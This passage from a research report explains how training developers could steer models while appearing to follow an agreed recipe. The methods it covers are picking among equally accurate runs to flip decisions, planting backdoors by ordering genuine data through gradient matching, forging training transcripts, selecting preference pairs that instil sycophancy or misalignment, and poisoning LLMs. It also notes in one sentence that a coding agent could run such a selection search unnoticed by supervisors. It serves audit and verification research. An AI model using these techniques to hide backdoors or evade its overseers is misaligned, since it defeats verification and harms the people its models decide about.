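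The difference is smaller for Olmo 3, an open model family that includes versions trained to reason at length before answering. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, including about nine days of post-training. Those nine days included several attempts at each stage with different settings, so a single pass would have taken less time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the final training runs for the whole Olmo 3 series used about 1.49 million processor-hours, of which pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.05 million.

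Post-training the most advanced models may now take a lot of compute, because developers do much more reinforcement learning than before. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than went into pretraining the base model. Reinforcement learning also uses processors less efficiently, since the model spends much of the time generating text. The research group Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that processors reach 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% during pretraining. If a company uses as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, 100 complete repetitions of post-training are infeasible for all but the smallest models.

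A developer may not need to repeat the whole training run each time. It can rerun only the last stage, or stop a run early if the model looks unpromising. It is also normal to post-train a single base model more than once. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o.

### Choosing a model to get one decision

A developer may care about one answer rather than an average. For example, it may want a particular answer on whether a bank should lend to a certain person. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how far a company could get by training many equally accurate models and keeping one that gives the answer it wants. They call this *soft manipulation*, as opposed to *hard manipulation*, in which the company edits a finished model's parameters directly.

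They used four public datasets about people. To find the model an honest analyst would have chosen for each dataset, they trained several hundred candidates and kept the one with the lowest Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what actually happened. They then built a larger pool of between 2,398 and 2,782 models per dataset, most of them in four versions with different adjustments to the predicted probabilities. From this pool they kept the models whose Brier score was at most 1% worse than that of the honest analyst's model. They then counted the people for whom at least one of these models reversed the decision of the honest analyst's model.

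| Dataset and prediction | Models within 1% | Decisions that a developer could reverse | The same, when models must pass several tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC: will a credit applicant repay? | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| COMPAS: will the police rearrest a defendant within two years? | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Adult: does a person earn over $50,000? | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit: is an applicant a good risk? | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

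These percentages are the share of decisions that a developer could have reversed individually by choosing a model from the pool. Different decisions may have required different models. The result was also sensitive to the 1% limit. At 5%, a developer could have reversed 61.9% of the HELOC decisions, and at 0.1% none of them. On the German data, 41.5% remained reversible even at 0.1%.

The last column shows the results after Chou and colleagues added four requirements. A model also had to rank people about as well as the best model, pass two checks on whether its probabilities were realistic, and not treat disadvantaged groups significantly worse than the honest model did. (They had no data on such groups for HELOC, so only the other three requirements applied there.) The added requirements removed about a quarter to two fifths of the reversible decisions.

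Selection could also change a conclusion about a whole population. Chou and colleagues trained models on California wildfires from 2003 to 2020 to estimate how much of the risk of extreme fire growth was due to climate change. The honest model's estimate was 32%. Among models with nearly the same accuracy, estimates ranged from −11% to 48%. A negative figure would mean that climate change had made such fires less likely. When the models also had to pass additional tests, the estimates ranged from 1% to 32%. A company facing a lawsuit over fire damage would have a reason to prefer the bottom of that range.

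For an agreed training recipe, these results are probably an upper limit. Besides the seed, Chou and colleagues varied the type of model (they used six), the settings and the treatment of the data. Just a small part of each pool consisted of reruns that differed only in the seed, and they don't report results for those reruns separately. A recipe that fixed everything but the seed would leave a developer fewer models to choose from. Chou and colleagues also used models that work on tabular data, and they say language models may behave differently.

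This kind of selection can happen even if the developer isn't scheming. Chou and colleagues point out that a coding agent told only to find the model that does best on some measure could run the same search without its supervisors noticing.

### Which audits would reveal the selection?

Chou and colleagues considered what an auditor would see and worked out which kinds of audit would reveal each practice. They did not stage any audits, and they assumed that fear of penalties would keep the developer from lying outright in its documents.

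| What the auditor receives | Edited parameters | A model selected from many |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and the model's outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the chance to test the model with new inputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a search plan that the developer registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

An auditor with the data and code can detect an edited model, because repeating the training produces the unedited one. A model selected from many runs passes this check, since the code and data do produce it. A training transcript gives a verifier much the same information, so the verifier can't detect selection from it either. Chou and colleagues recommend proof of training only as a remedy for edited parameters, and note that such proofs "only certify the possibility of this computation". To detect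 selection, they rely on *pre-registration*, in which the developer commits to a plan for the search before training starts.

Existing rules seldom go that far. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, along with 11 court rulings, in areas such as insurance, hiring, credit scoring, bail decisions and forensic DNA analysis. They used a language model to help find candidates, then read the texts themselves. Every area required some documentation. In most, regulators or courts could ask to test the model and, in some cases, request its data or source code. None required pre-registration, although some scientists do it voluntarily.

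Chou and colleagues tested whether an auditor could expose a selected model by comparing it with a second one. They used Reconcile, an existing procedure that corrects whichever of two disagreeing models fits the observed outcomes less well. It settled many disagreements in favour of the honest model. But when they picked a model specifically to reverse a decision, its decision prevailed 2.1 to 6.7 times as often as that of a randomly picked model, depending on the dataset.

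### The case for choosing the best run

There are good reasons for choosing among runs. Bethard recommends it and argues that a developer who tries only one seed will underestimate what a method can do. Bethard is more worried about studies that use a single fixed seed, as 24 of the 85 surveyed articles did, and cites earlier work in which simple language models overtook more complicated ones once researchers had tuned their seeds. Although Singh and colleagues criticize the leaderboard, they also describe choosing between several finished candidates as a very common part of building a language model.

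Trying several seeds is also the only way to compare their effects. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, class the seed as an "arbitrary" choice because a developer can judge its effect only after training. They warn that training several models to keep one can be expensive, and that the chosen model may be overfitted to the test used to choose it. A rule that allowed only one run would avoid both problems, but it would also stop honest developers from measuring how much their results vary and from discarding an unusually unsafe run.

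In some areas a developer may even have a duty to look for alternatives. US law on *disparate impact* covers practices in employment, housing and credit that put a protected group at a disadvantage, even unintentionally. The plaintiff must first show that a practice has such an effect. The company can then defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need for it, but the plaintiff can still win by pointing to an alternative that meets the same need with less harm. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies should have to make a reasonable search for such alternatives before using an algorithm. If many models are equally accurate, a company can hardly claim that it needs a discriminatory one, and it can train other models much more easily than a rejected applicant can.

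This is a proposal for how courts and regulators should apply the law, and courts have disagreed about who has to prove what. The proposal has some precedent in federal guidelines from 1978, under which employers were supposed to look for less harmful alternatives when they justified a hiring test.

Black and colleagues also describe a successful search at the lending company Upstart, which agreed to let an independent monitor examine its credit model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants. It then tried different combinations of inputs and adjusted the model's settings, and found models that performed comparably and had less disparate impact.

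The monitor's search used much the same technique as soft manipulation, but for a different goal. Unlike soft manipulation, it involved an outsider who knew the goal and saw the alternatives. Under Black and colleagues' proposal, a model that a company had trained and rejected could become evidence in court that the company knew of a fairer option. That would give the company a reason to choose well, but it could also tempt the company to keep no record of the runs it discarded.

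## How can the order of unaltered data implant a behaviour?

Repeating a recipe will almost never produce a backdoor by chance, but a developer that controls the data order doesn't have to rely on chance. The idea goes back to Shumailov and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that they had planted backdoors in image classifiers using only genuine, correctly labelled training images. They did this by controlling which images went into each batch and the order of the batches. In some of their tests, the attacker could read the model's weights, as a developer always can.

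### The order-dependent term

In the example with one weight, the model ended at 5.5 or 3.5 depending on which of the two examples came last. The formula below generalizes this to an epoch of $N$ batches. It sorts the effects on the final weights by powers of the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \cdots + g_N) + \eta^2 \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on batch $j$, and $H_j$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, both measured at the starting weights $\theta_1$. The sum in brackets adds up the gradients of all the batches, so it is the same whatever order the batches come in.

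The last sum covers every pair in which batch $k$ comes before batch $j$, so it depends on the order of the batches. By the time batch $j$ arrives, each earlier batch $k$ has already moved the weights by about $-\eta g_k$, so the program computes the gradient of batch $j$ at a slightly different point. The matrix $H_j$ describes how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. In each pair, the earlier batch contributes its gradient and the later one contributes its second derivatives, so swapping the two changes the result. The terms the formula omits also depend on order, but they are small if the learning rate is small enough.

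For the one-weight model, both second derivatives are 1, the gradients at the starting weight of 0 are −2 and −10, and the learning rate is 0.5. The part that ignores order gives $0 - 0.5 \times (-2 - 10) = 6$. If the 2 comes first, the correction is $0.25 \times (-2) = -0.5$ and the weight ends at 5.5. If the 10 comes first, the correction is −2.5 and the weight ends at 3.5.

Shumailov and colleagues also worked out when a sorted order is sure to increase this term. They considered a model with one weight and a large number of batches, whose gradients follow a normal distribution with a positive mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The second derivatives lie between $m$ and $M$. Going from the largest gradient to the smallest then increases the expected value of the term, compared with a random order, if

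$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu} \ge \sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m} - 1\right)$$

So the attacker needs gradients that differ a lot. If the second derivatives are all equal, any spread is enough, but if the largest is twice the smallest, $\sigma$ has to be at least 1.8 times $\mu$. Averaging over a batch of 32 random examples makes the gradient vary about 5.7 times less than that of a single example, while its mean stays the same. Rearranging ready-made batches should therefore have a much weaker effect than sorting individual examples into new batches.

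### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three ways of interfering with the batches:

- *Batch reordering* leaves the contents of each random batch alone and changes the sequence of the batches.
- *Batch reshuffling* sorts the individual examples into new batches. Each example still appears once per epoch.
- *Batch replacement* swaps examples or whole batches for others from the same dataset, so some examples can appear repeatedly and others not at all.

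Computing the order-dependent term for a real network takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used the loss as a rough substitute, since examples that a model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients. They ranked the batches or examples by loss and tried four sequences. The first ran from low to high loss and the second from high to low. The third alternated between the two ends of the ranking and worked inwards, and the fourth started in the middle and worked outwards. Curriculum learning uses similar rankings to help a model learn, whereas these sequences were meant to stop it from learning anything general.

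The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and AG News, which contains news stories sorted by topic. The attacker only recorded the data during the first epoch and began to interfere in the second. The table gives accuracy on test data for a batch size of 32, and the ranges cover the four sequences.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
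|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Batches reordered | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples reshuffled | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

The last row needs some explanation. For each run, Shumailov and colleagues reported the epoch with the lowest test loss. In the reshuffled runs, they say, this was always the first epoch, when the attacker was still only watching. In almost all later epochs the image models did little better than guess, which on CIFAR-10 means about 10% accuracy. The figures for CIFAR-10 thus make the attack look milder than it was. (For CIFAR-100 the explanation is hard to accept, because the same table lists training accuracies of 96% or more, far too high for a first epoch.)

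Most of the drop to about 79% under reordering probably came from replayed data, not from the order. In those runs the attacker kept replaying the batches from the first epoch, including their random crops and rotations, whereas ordinary training would have drawn new batches and crops each time. Shumailov and colleagues also ran a version in which the attacker drew fresh data in every epoch and changed only the sequence of the batches. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then between 89.4% and 90.3%, at most 1.1 points below normal. However, they list no run with replayed batches in random order that would confirm that the replay caused most of the drop. Reshuffling did severe damage even with fresh data, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 never exceeded 35.2% at this batch size.

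A short intervention can have lasting effects. In one experiment, the attacker changed the data order only during epoch 10 of 100. The most harmful order filled each batch with images of a single class, and it reduced accuracy for more than 90 epochs.

The weakness also appears outside neural networks. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points by gradient descent, one point at a time. When the points were sorted by error, the line kept swinging around the correct answer without settling, though larger batches reduced the swings.

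A developer would rarely want to ruin its own model, so these results matter less for an agreement on safety training than the backdoor does.

### Imitating poisoned data with genuine data

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to add the trigger to some training images and give them a false label. An inspector who searches the dataset may find these images. Shumailov and colleagues avoided this risk by relying on how training works: each update depends only on a batch's average gradient. Two completely different batches can have almost the same average gradient and so change the model in almost the same way.

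The one-weight model can illustrate this. Suppose that the agreed dataset contains the answers 4 and 10, and that a developer wants the effect of training on a 7, which the recipe forbids. The gradient for a 7 would be $w - 7$. A batch made up of the 4 and the 10 has the average gradient

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(w-4) + (w-10)\big] = w - 7$$

so the weight moves exactly as if the model had trained on a 7. There are limits, however. If 10 is the highest answer in the dataset, no batch can imitate a 20.

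In a real network, the attacker first computes the gradient that a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ would produce, without training the model on it. The attacker then looks for a batch $X_i$ of genuine examples whose gradient is as close as possible:

$$\min_{X_i} \big\| \nabla \hat{L}(\hat{X}, \theta_k) - \nabla \hat{L}(X_i, \theta_k) \big\|$$

Training on $X_i$ moves the model roughly where the poisoned batch would have moved it. Finding the best batch is intractable, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 random batches and took the closest. The matches were crude. In their plot, the error falls by only about a quarter, mostly within the first hundred draws. The attack doesn't require close matches, however, because several approximate updates in the same direction can add up.

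The theory behind the attack assumes that genuine gradients vary in every possible direction. This can't strictly be true in the paper's experiments, since 50,000 images supply at most 50,000 independent directions and the network has millions of weights. There will always be part of a poisoned gradient that genuine gradients can't reproduce. The attack works if the part they can reproduce is enough to teach the model the trigger, and that may depend on the trigger.

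### How well did the backdoors work?

Shumailov and colleagues tested two triggers on VGG16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10. One trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole image, and the other was nine white lines near the top. *Trigger accuracy* is the share of test images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. With ten classes, random guessing would score about 10%. An attacker without access to the model had to use the gradients of a stand-in model. These results are for a batch size of 32, and the ± figures are standard deviations across target classes.

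| Training data | Accuracy on normal images | Trigger accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine images in random batches | 79.6% | 10.9% ± 1.5 |
| Images altered to contain the trigger | 73.3% | 99.7% ± 0.2 |
| Chosen genuine images, flag trigger, with model access | 78.5% | 91.0% ± 13.0 |
| Chosen genuine images, flag trigger, without access | 80.2% | 56.3% ± 19.6 |
| Chosen genuine images, line trigger, with model access | 78.0% | 33.9% ± 7.4 |
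| Chosen genuine images, line trigger, without access | 80.8% | 17.6% ± 3.7 |

Shumailov and colleagues emphasize success rates of 91% ± 13 with access to the model and 68% ± 19 without it, compared with 99% for altered data. Both reordering results are for the flag trigger, and the 68% comes from a batch size of 128. The line trigger worked far less well. The large standard deviations mean that some target classes were much easier to reach than others.

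The results with model access are the relevant ones for a developer. With the flag trigger, the method worked nearly as well as ordinary poisoning and reduced accuracy on normal images by only about one point. A verifier who tested the model without knowing the trigger would probably see nothing unusual.

Larger batches made the attack weaker. With model access, the flag trigger's accuracy fell from 91% at a batch size of 32 to 77% at 64 and 69% at 128. One likely reason is that large random batches have similar average gradients, so 300 draws offer less variety. Developers of large language models use far larger batches, but they could also use a better search method than random draws.

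The method also worked on text, but less reliably. Shumailov and colleagues used a string of 50 commas as the trigger for a very small text classifier. At a batch size of 32, trigger accuracy was 69%, compared with 16% after normal training. At a batch size of 128, it was only 5%.

Changing the model's answer for one image was easier. After ten epochs of normal training, three to five chosen batches were enough for two of the four networks tested. A third needed about ten batches, and VGG16 needed about 50. None lost more than 10% in accuracy.

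### Does the backdoor need repeated examples?

The published backdoor experiments changed how often images appeared as well as their order. Shumailov and colleagues classify the backdoor as batch replacement, the method in which examples can repeat or drop out. For ten epochs, they inserted up to 20 chosen batches for every 50,000 ordinary images, and then they trained on chosen batches alone. At a batch size of 32, the inserted batches added up to 640 extra image appearances per epoch. They label the backdoor rows in their results table "only reordered natural data", which is true of the images but doesn't mention the repetition.

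(They describe the final phase inconsistently, with 80 chosen batches in the main text, 10 in the caption of the results table and 90 in an appendix. They also report that most models had learned the trigger after three to five.)

A recipe that requires each example to appear exactly once per epoch would therefore exclude the attack as demonstrated. A verifier with the training transcript could enforce this rule by counting how often each example appears. The rule would still allow reordering and reshuffling, since both use every example once.

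The rule might not stop a modified backdoor either. Eighty batches of 32 images make up about 5% of an epoch, so a developer might be able to assemble matching batches from images not yet used in that epoch. The developer would have fewer images to choose from and could not reuse the best ones. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the backdoor would survive these conditions. The original experiments also ended with the chosen batches, so they do not show whether further ordinary training would have erased the backdoor.

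### How much choice does a data order offer?

Counting options gives a rough comparison of the methods. A choice between two equally available options is one bit, so picking one of $n$ options uses $\log_2 n$ bits. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make about 1,563 batches of 32.

| What the developer chooses | Bits of choice |
|---|---|
| One of 1,000 finished runs | 10 |
| A 32-bit seed | 32 at most |
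| One of 300 candidates for each of 80 batches | About 660 |
| The sequence of 1,563 ready-made batches | About 14,000 |
| The order of 50,000 examples | About 700,000 |

The last figure is $\log_2(50{,}000!)$. It somewhat overstates the useful freedom, because rearranging examples within a batch doesn't change the average gradient. Excluding those rearrangements leaves about 520,000 bits.

Bits measure how many options a developer has, but most of those options lead to similar models. When Chang and colleagues varied the data order at random, they found no clear effect on which jailbreaks worked. To benefit from having so many options, a developer needs a way to recognize a useful order. Gradient matching makes this possible by evaluating each batch separately.

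Judging batches separately is also far more efficient than judging whole runs. Suppose, for simplicity, that only one direction of change matters, that random batches push the model along it by normally distributed amounts, and that the pushes add up. The best of 300 batches then pushes the model about 2.9 standard deviations further than an average batch, so choosing the best batch at each of 80 updates gains $80 \times 2.9$, or about 230 standard deviations. The total of 80 random pushes has a standard deviation only $\sqrt{80}$, or about 8.9, times that of a single push. A developer that made 300 complete sequences at random and kept the best would therefore gain $2.9 \times 8.9$, or about 26 of the same standard deviations.

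Both methods use similar amounts of compute in this example, because each computes 24,000 batch gradients, as many as in about 15 epochs. But the comparison favours whole runs, because it assumes they last only 80 updates, and real runs are far longer.

A short seed can't encode this many choices. The probability that at least one 32-bit seed would produce ten consecutive batches at a given point in training, each as well matched as the best of 300, is roughly one in $10^{15}$. A recipe that derives the order from a short seed would therefore rule out almost every order a developer might construct, even if the developer could pick the seed.

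### Would the training transcript reveal a chosen order?

A verifier could detect the loss-based sequences fairly easily. It can use the saved checkpoints to estimate each batch's loss and check whether the losses rise, fall or alternate in a regular pattern.

Batches chosen by gradient matching are much harder to recognize, because their distinguishing feature is a resemblance to a poisoned gradient that the verifier can't compute without knowing the trigger and the target class. General tests of randomness may not help either. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes tampered random number generators that passed the official test suite of NIST, the US standards institute.

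Code written in good faith can also produce unusual orders. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) searched GitHub and found about 10,800 files that shuffled the examples before dividing them into batches, and 290 that made the batches first and then shuffled the batches. In those 290 files, the same examples stay together in every epoch. If a verifier found fixed batches in a transcript, the cause would often be an ordinary programming mistake.

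Someone could also use gradient matching to lie about the training data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this *forging* in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. (Shumailov is a co-author, so it isn't independent work.) They consider a company that has promised to remove someone's data from a model. The company leaves the model unchanged, finds batches without that person's data that would have produced nearly the same updates, and gives the verifier a transcript containing those batches instead of the real ones. A developer could try the same trick to hide poisoned data.

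Forging seems to fail against a careful verifier. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared the errors of forged batches with the errors that hardware and software noise cause when an update is honestly recomputed, using four small networks with up to 5.7 million weights. Replacing a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger than the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16, a less precise format. Replacing a single example in a large batch sometimes brought the error close to the noise, but not consistently throughout training.

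Suliman and colleagues also studied whether perfect forgeries exist. They found that, for simple networks, infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers can produce the same gradient. But a forger needs valid examples, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255, and the researchers suspect that finding them may be computationally infeasible.

None of this exposes a developer that trains on the chosen batches and declares them truthfully. The mismatch between the genuine gradient and the poisoned one makes the backdoor less accurate, but the mismatch doesn't appear in the recomputation.

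The same distinction limits some proposed defences. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving cryptographically that a model has unlearned certain data, includes measures against two forging methods, one of which requires the adversary to control how batches are sampled. But its forgery game concerns batches that hide the use of forbidden data, and a developer who only chooses the data's order hasn't used any. Shumailov and colleagues propose a more direct remedy, that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

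### Evidence since 2021

Later theory supports the claim that an adversarial order can slow training. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyses training problems in which one set of variables is adjusted to lower a quantity and another to raise it. It derives how fast two standard methods converge when an adversary picks the order of the examples in every epoch. Its results are consistent with the loss of accuracy and speed under reshuffling, but it doesn't analyse backdoors.

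Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the backdoor or a test of pure reordering on a large language model. The evidence that order alone can implant a chosen behaviour therefore comes from one group's experiments with small classifiers, and those experiments repeated examples instead of only reordering them.

Related techniques do work with language models, but they change the data. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to pretraining so that a model learns to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appears in the training data. The attacker designs new text whose gradient resembles that of the secret pair and scatters it through the dataset. A verifier that compared the data with an earlier commitment would detect the added text.

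A closer parallel uses only existing data. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali and colleagues, 2026) introduced *logit-linear selection*, which works on the pairs of better and worse answers used in post-training. It scores each pair by how much an instruction, such as one to love owls, would increase a language model's preference for the better answer over the worse one. Suppose the model normally gives the better answer twice the probability of the worse one, and six times the probability with the instruction. The instruction triples the ratio, so the pair gets a positive score. The selected pairs seem unrelated to the instruction, but training on them moves a model towards the behaviour the instruction describes.

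*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested this with two traits that matter for safety, sycophancy and misalignment. It used a one-billion-parameter model for scoring and selected 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public dataset to instil one trait or the other. Every model trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than it did before training or after training on a random subset. The effect also appeared in models other than the one used for scoring. The paper's detection method, SALVE, recovered signs of the traits from the selected data, which suggests that a verifier who knew which pairs the developer had used could look for such effects.

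This method leaves out about 97% of the pairs, so a rule that every example must appear exactly once per epoch would forbid it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) selected less strictly from some datasets, and for one of them used every pair with a positive score, but still dropped the rest. A developer bound by the rule could only move the high-scoring pairs elsewhere in training, for example to the end. No published experiment seems to show whether that would have a similar effect.

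## What else has been controlled through data order?

A developer can steer some properties of a model without repeating or dropping any examples. Ganesh and colleagues reordered the examples in a single epoch of training for a small network that predicts people's incomes. This changed how accurate the network was for women and for men, with little effect on its overall accuracy.

The data covered 195,665 people in California in 2018. The network used ten facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. It had one hidden layer of 64 neurons. A normal run lasted 300 epochs, with batches of 128 people.

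Their main measure of unfairness was *average odds*, which compares the model's hits and false alarms in two groups:

$$AO = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|TPR_{\text{women}} - TPR_{\text{men}}| + |FPR_{\text{women}} - FPR_{\text{men}}|\big)$$

The true positive rate ($TPR$) is the share of high earners the model correctly identifies. The false positive rate ($FPR$) is the share of other people it wrongly classes as high earners. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of high-earning women and 80% of high-earning men, and wrongly classes 8% of the other women and 14% of the other men as high earners. The gaps between women and men are 10 and 6 percentage points, so its average odds are (10 + 6) / 2, or 8 percentage points. A score of zero means that both rates are the same for women and men.

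### Separating shuffling from initialization

Average odds varied widely between runs of the same recipe, much more than overall performance did. To find the cause, Ganesh and colleagues trained three sets of 50 models, varying the initialization, the shuffling, or both. Varying only the shuffling produced as wide a spread in average odds as varying both, while varying only the initialization produced a much narrower one.

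From epoch 100 to epoch 300, the average odds of two runs with the same data order but different starting weights rose and fell almost in step, with an average correlation of about 0.94. For runs with the same starting weights but different orders, the correlation was about 0.04. Two other datasets gave similar results. Heavy dropout weakened the pattern, but even at a rate of 30% the correlations were 0.80 and 0.13.

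The gap between women and men was so unstable because the dataset contained few high-earning women. The share of these women for whom the model changed its prediction at least once after epoch 100 was almost twice that of any other group.

The most recent updates had the largest effect on a model's fairness. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 checkpoints, taken from various points in 50 runs, on the same sequence of batches. The batches came from the end of an epoch that had left another model unusually fair or unfair. Within one epoch, or 1,070 batches, the checkpoints converged on that model's level of fairness, whatever their earlier training had been. Batches picked at random from the same epoch also made the checkpoints more alike, but didn't bring them to that level.

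### One rearranged epoch

Ganesh and colleagues then designed their own data orders. They chose a ratio of high-earning to lower-earning women and filled the last batches of the epoch in exactly that ratio until they ran out of people to maintain it. They put everyone else at the beginning in random order, so each person still appeared once.

They trained 50 finished models for one more epoch on each such order. Changing the ratio shifted accuracy between the groups. Overall accuracy fell noticeably at extreme ratios but changed little at moderate ones. (They show the shifts in charts and don't state their exact size.)

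One epoch at a ratio of 1:1 made the ordinary model about as fair as models trained with established methods for reducing bias. A ratio of 1:3 made it less fair than before while preserving its overall accuracy. The 1:3 order also increased the bias of models trained with two of those methods. The method that gives more weight to under-represented groups could not make up for the order, but the one that penalizes the gap between groups throughout training limited the increase in bias.

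This is better evidence for the effect of order alone than the published backdoor experiments, which repeated some images. A rule that every example must appear exactly once per epoch would not prevent the method. It is much easier than gradient matching, since the developer only has to sort people by group and label. A verifier could detect it by comparing the examples at the end of the epoch with the rest, but would need to know which groups to compare.

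Ganesh and colleagues also found that choosing among checkpoints from one run can replace choosing among separate runs. The average odds of one run's checkpoints, taken after each of its last 200 epochs, had almost the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. Picking the best of 50 checkpoints from one run worked as well as picking the best of 50 runs, and took about a fiftieth of the compute. They proposed this as a way to measure variation, but a developer could use it to decide when to stop training, unless the recipe fixes the number of epochs.

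### Can the order itself teach a model something?

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that order can carry information found in no single example. The experiment used addition modulo 9,973, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9,973. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. LeDoux trained it with four data orders, keeping the data and starting weights the same:

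| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same in every epoch | 99.5% after 487 epochs |
| One random shuffle, repeated in every epoch | 99.5% after 659 epochs |
| A fresh random shuffle in every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

The order also affected how the successful models solved the problem. Networks can do modular addition by representing numbers as combinations of waves, and many frequencies work. In the model trained on the order based on 99, the strongest frequency by the third epoch was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. LeDoux repeated this order with six seeds, each of which also produced a different sample of pairs. The frequency 101 emerged every time, although one of the six models never learned to add reliably.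 The repeated random shuffle succeeded with all six seeds. LeDoux tested the other two orders with only one seed.

LeDoux explains this with the same order-dependent term that makes the data-ordering attack possible. The term's combined effect grows in proportion to the number of updates if the order stays the same, but only with the square root of that number if the data is freshly shuffled.

The results show that order can determine which solution a network finds and, when data are scarce, whether it finds one at all. They don't show that order can teach a model something its data contradict, because every frequency can be used to compute the same addition rule. The effect was also much smaller when data were plentiful. In a version with a smaller modulus and 26.5% of all pairs, the fresh shuffle also succeeded, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster.

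Checks on the content of training data would miss this channel, as LeDoux warns, but a training transcript also records the order of the data. A verifier could easily see that the data was sorted or that the same order repeated in every epoch.

### A harmful opening sequence

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, changed the data order only at the beginning of training. They exploited a weakness of ReLU, a common function that turns a neuron's negative results into zeros. A neuron whose result is negative for every example outputs only zeros and stops learning.

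Their program searched 5,000 images of handwritten digits for an opening sequence that would push neurons into this state. At each position, it tried each unused image next and kept the one that left the lowest sum of weights in a chosen layer. Building a sequence of 100 images took almost half a million trials.

The effect was small. After five epochs, a model that began training on the 100 chosen images reached 95.04% accuracy, compared with 95.93% for ordinary training on the same 60,000 images. A sequence of 50 images did less damage than one of 20. Each condition was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

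Li and colleagues did much more damage by adding data. In most cases, 200 synthetic images labelled as the same digit lowered accuracy to about 86–88%, even though the program shuffled them in with the rest.

### The placement of poisoned examples

Order can also change how well ordinary data poisoning works. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data.

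In separate experiments, the researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. They put the poisoned examples at the beginning or end of the training data, or scattered them throughout.

With a constant learning rate, scattering the poisoned examples worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100, but 20 were too few. Putting them at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because later training on harmless examples weakened the backdoor and could eventually remove it. Even so, 20 examples sometimes worked better at the beginning than at the end. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this, but suspect that training on harmless examples first made the backdoor harder to learn. When they cut the total number of examples from 10,000 to 1,000, they needed fewer poisoned examples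 at the end.

When the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, scattered examples still worked, but examples at the end stopped working because the last updates were too small.

The position of the poisoned data mattered less in a test on pretraining. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from three points, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 batches. With the same learning rate at each point, four batches of poisoned text were enough to make the model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Further training on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly.

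All of these attacks need poisoned examples, so a developer could carry them out mainly through data order only if the agreed dataset already contained some. This could happen if, for instance, someone had planted them on the web before the developer collected the data.

### Why the end of training isn't always decisive

The one-weight model shows how the learning rate determines the influence of the last example. Each update keeps a share $1-\eta$ of the old weight and adds a share $\eta$ of the current answer. The influence of example $i$ on the final weight is therefore

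$$c_i = \eta_i \prod_{j>i} (1-\eta_j)$$

where $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at that update and the product covers all later updates. The table compares a constant rate with a falling one over four updates.

| Update | Constant rate | Influence | Falling rate | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.4 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |

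With a constant rate the last example dominates, but with the falling rate it has the least influence of the four.

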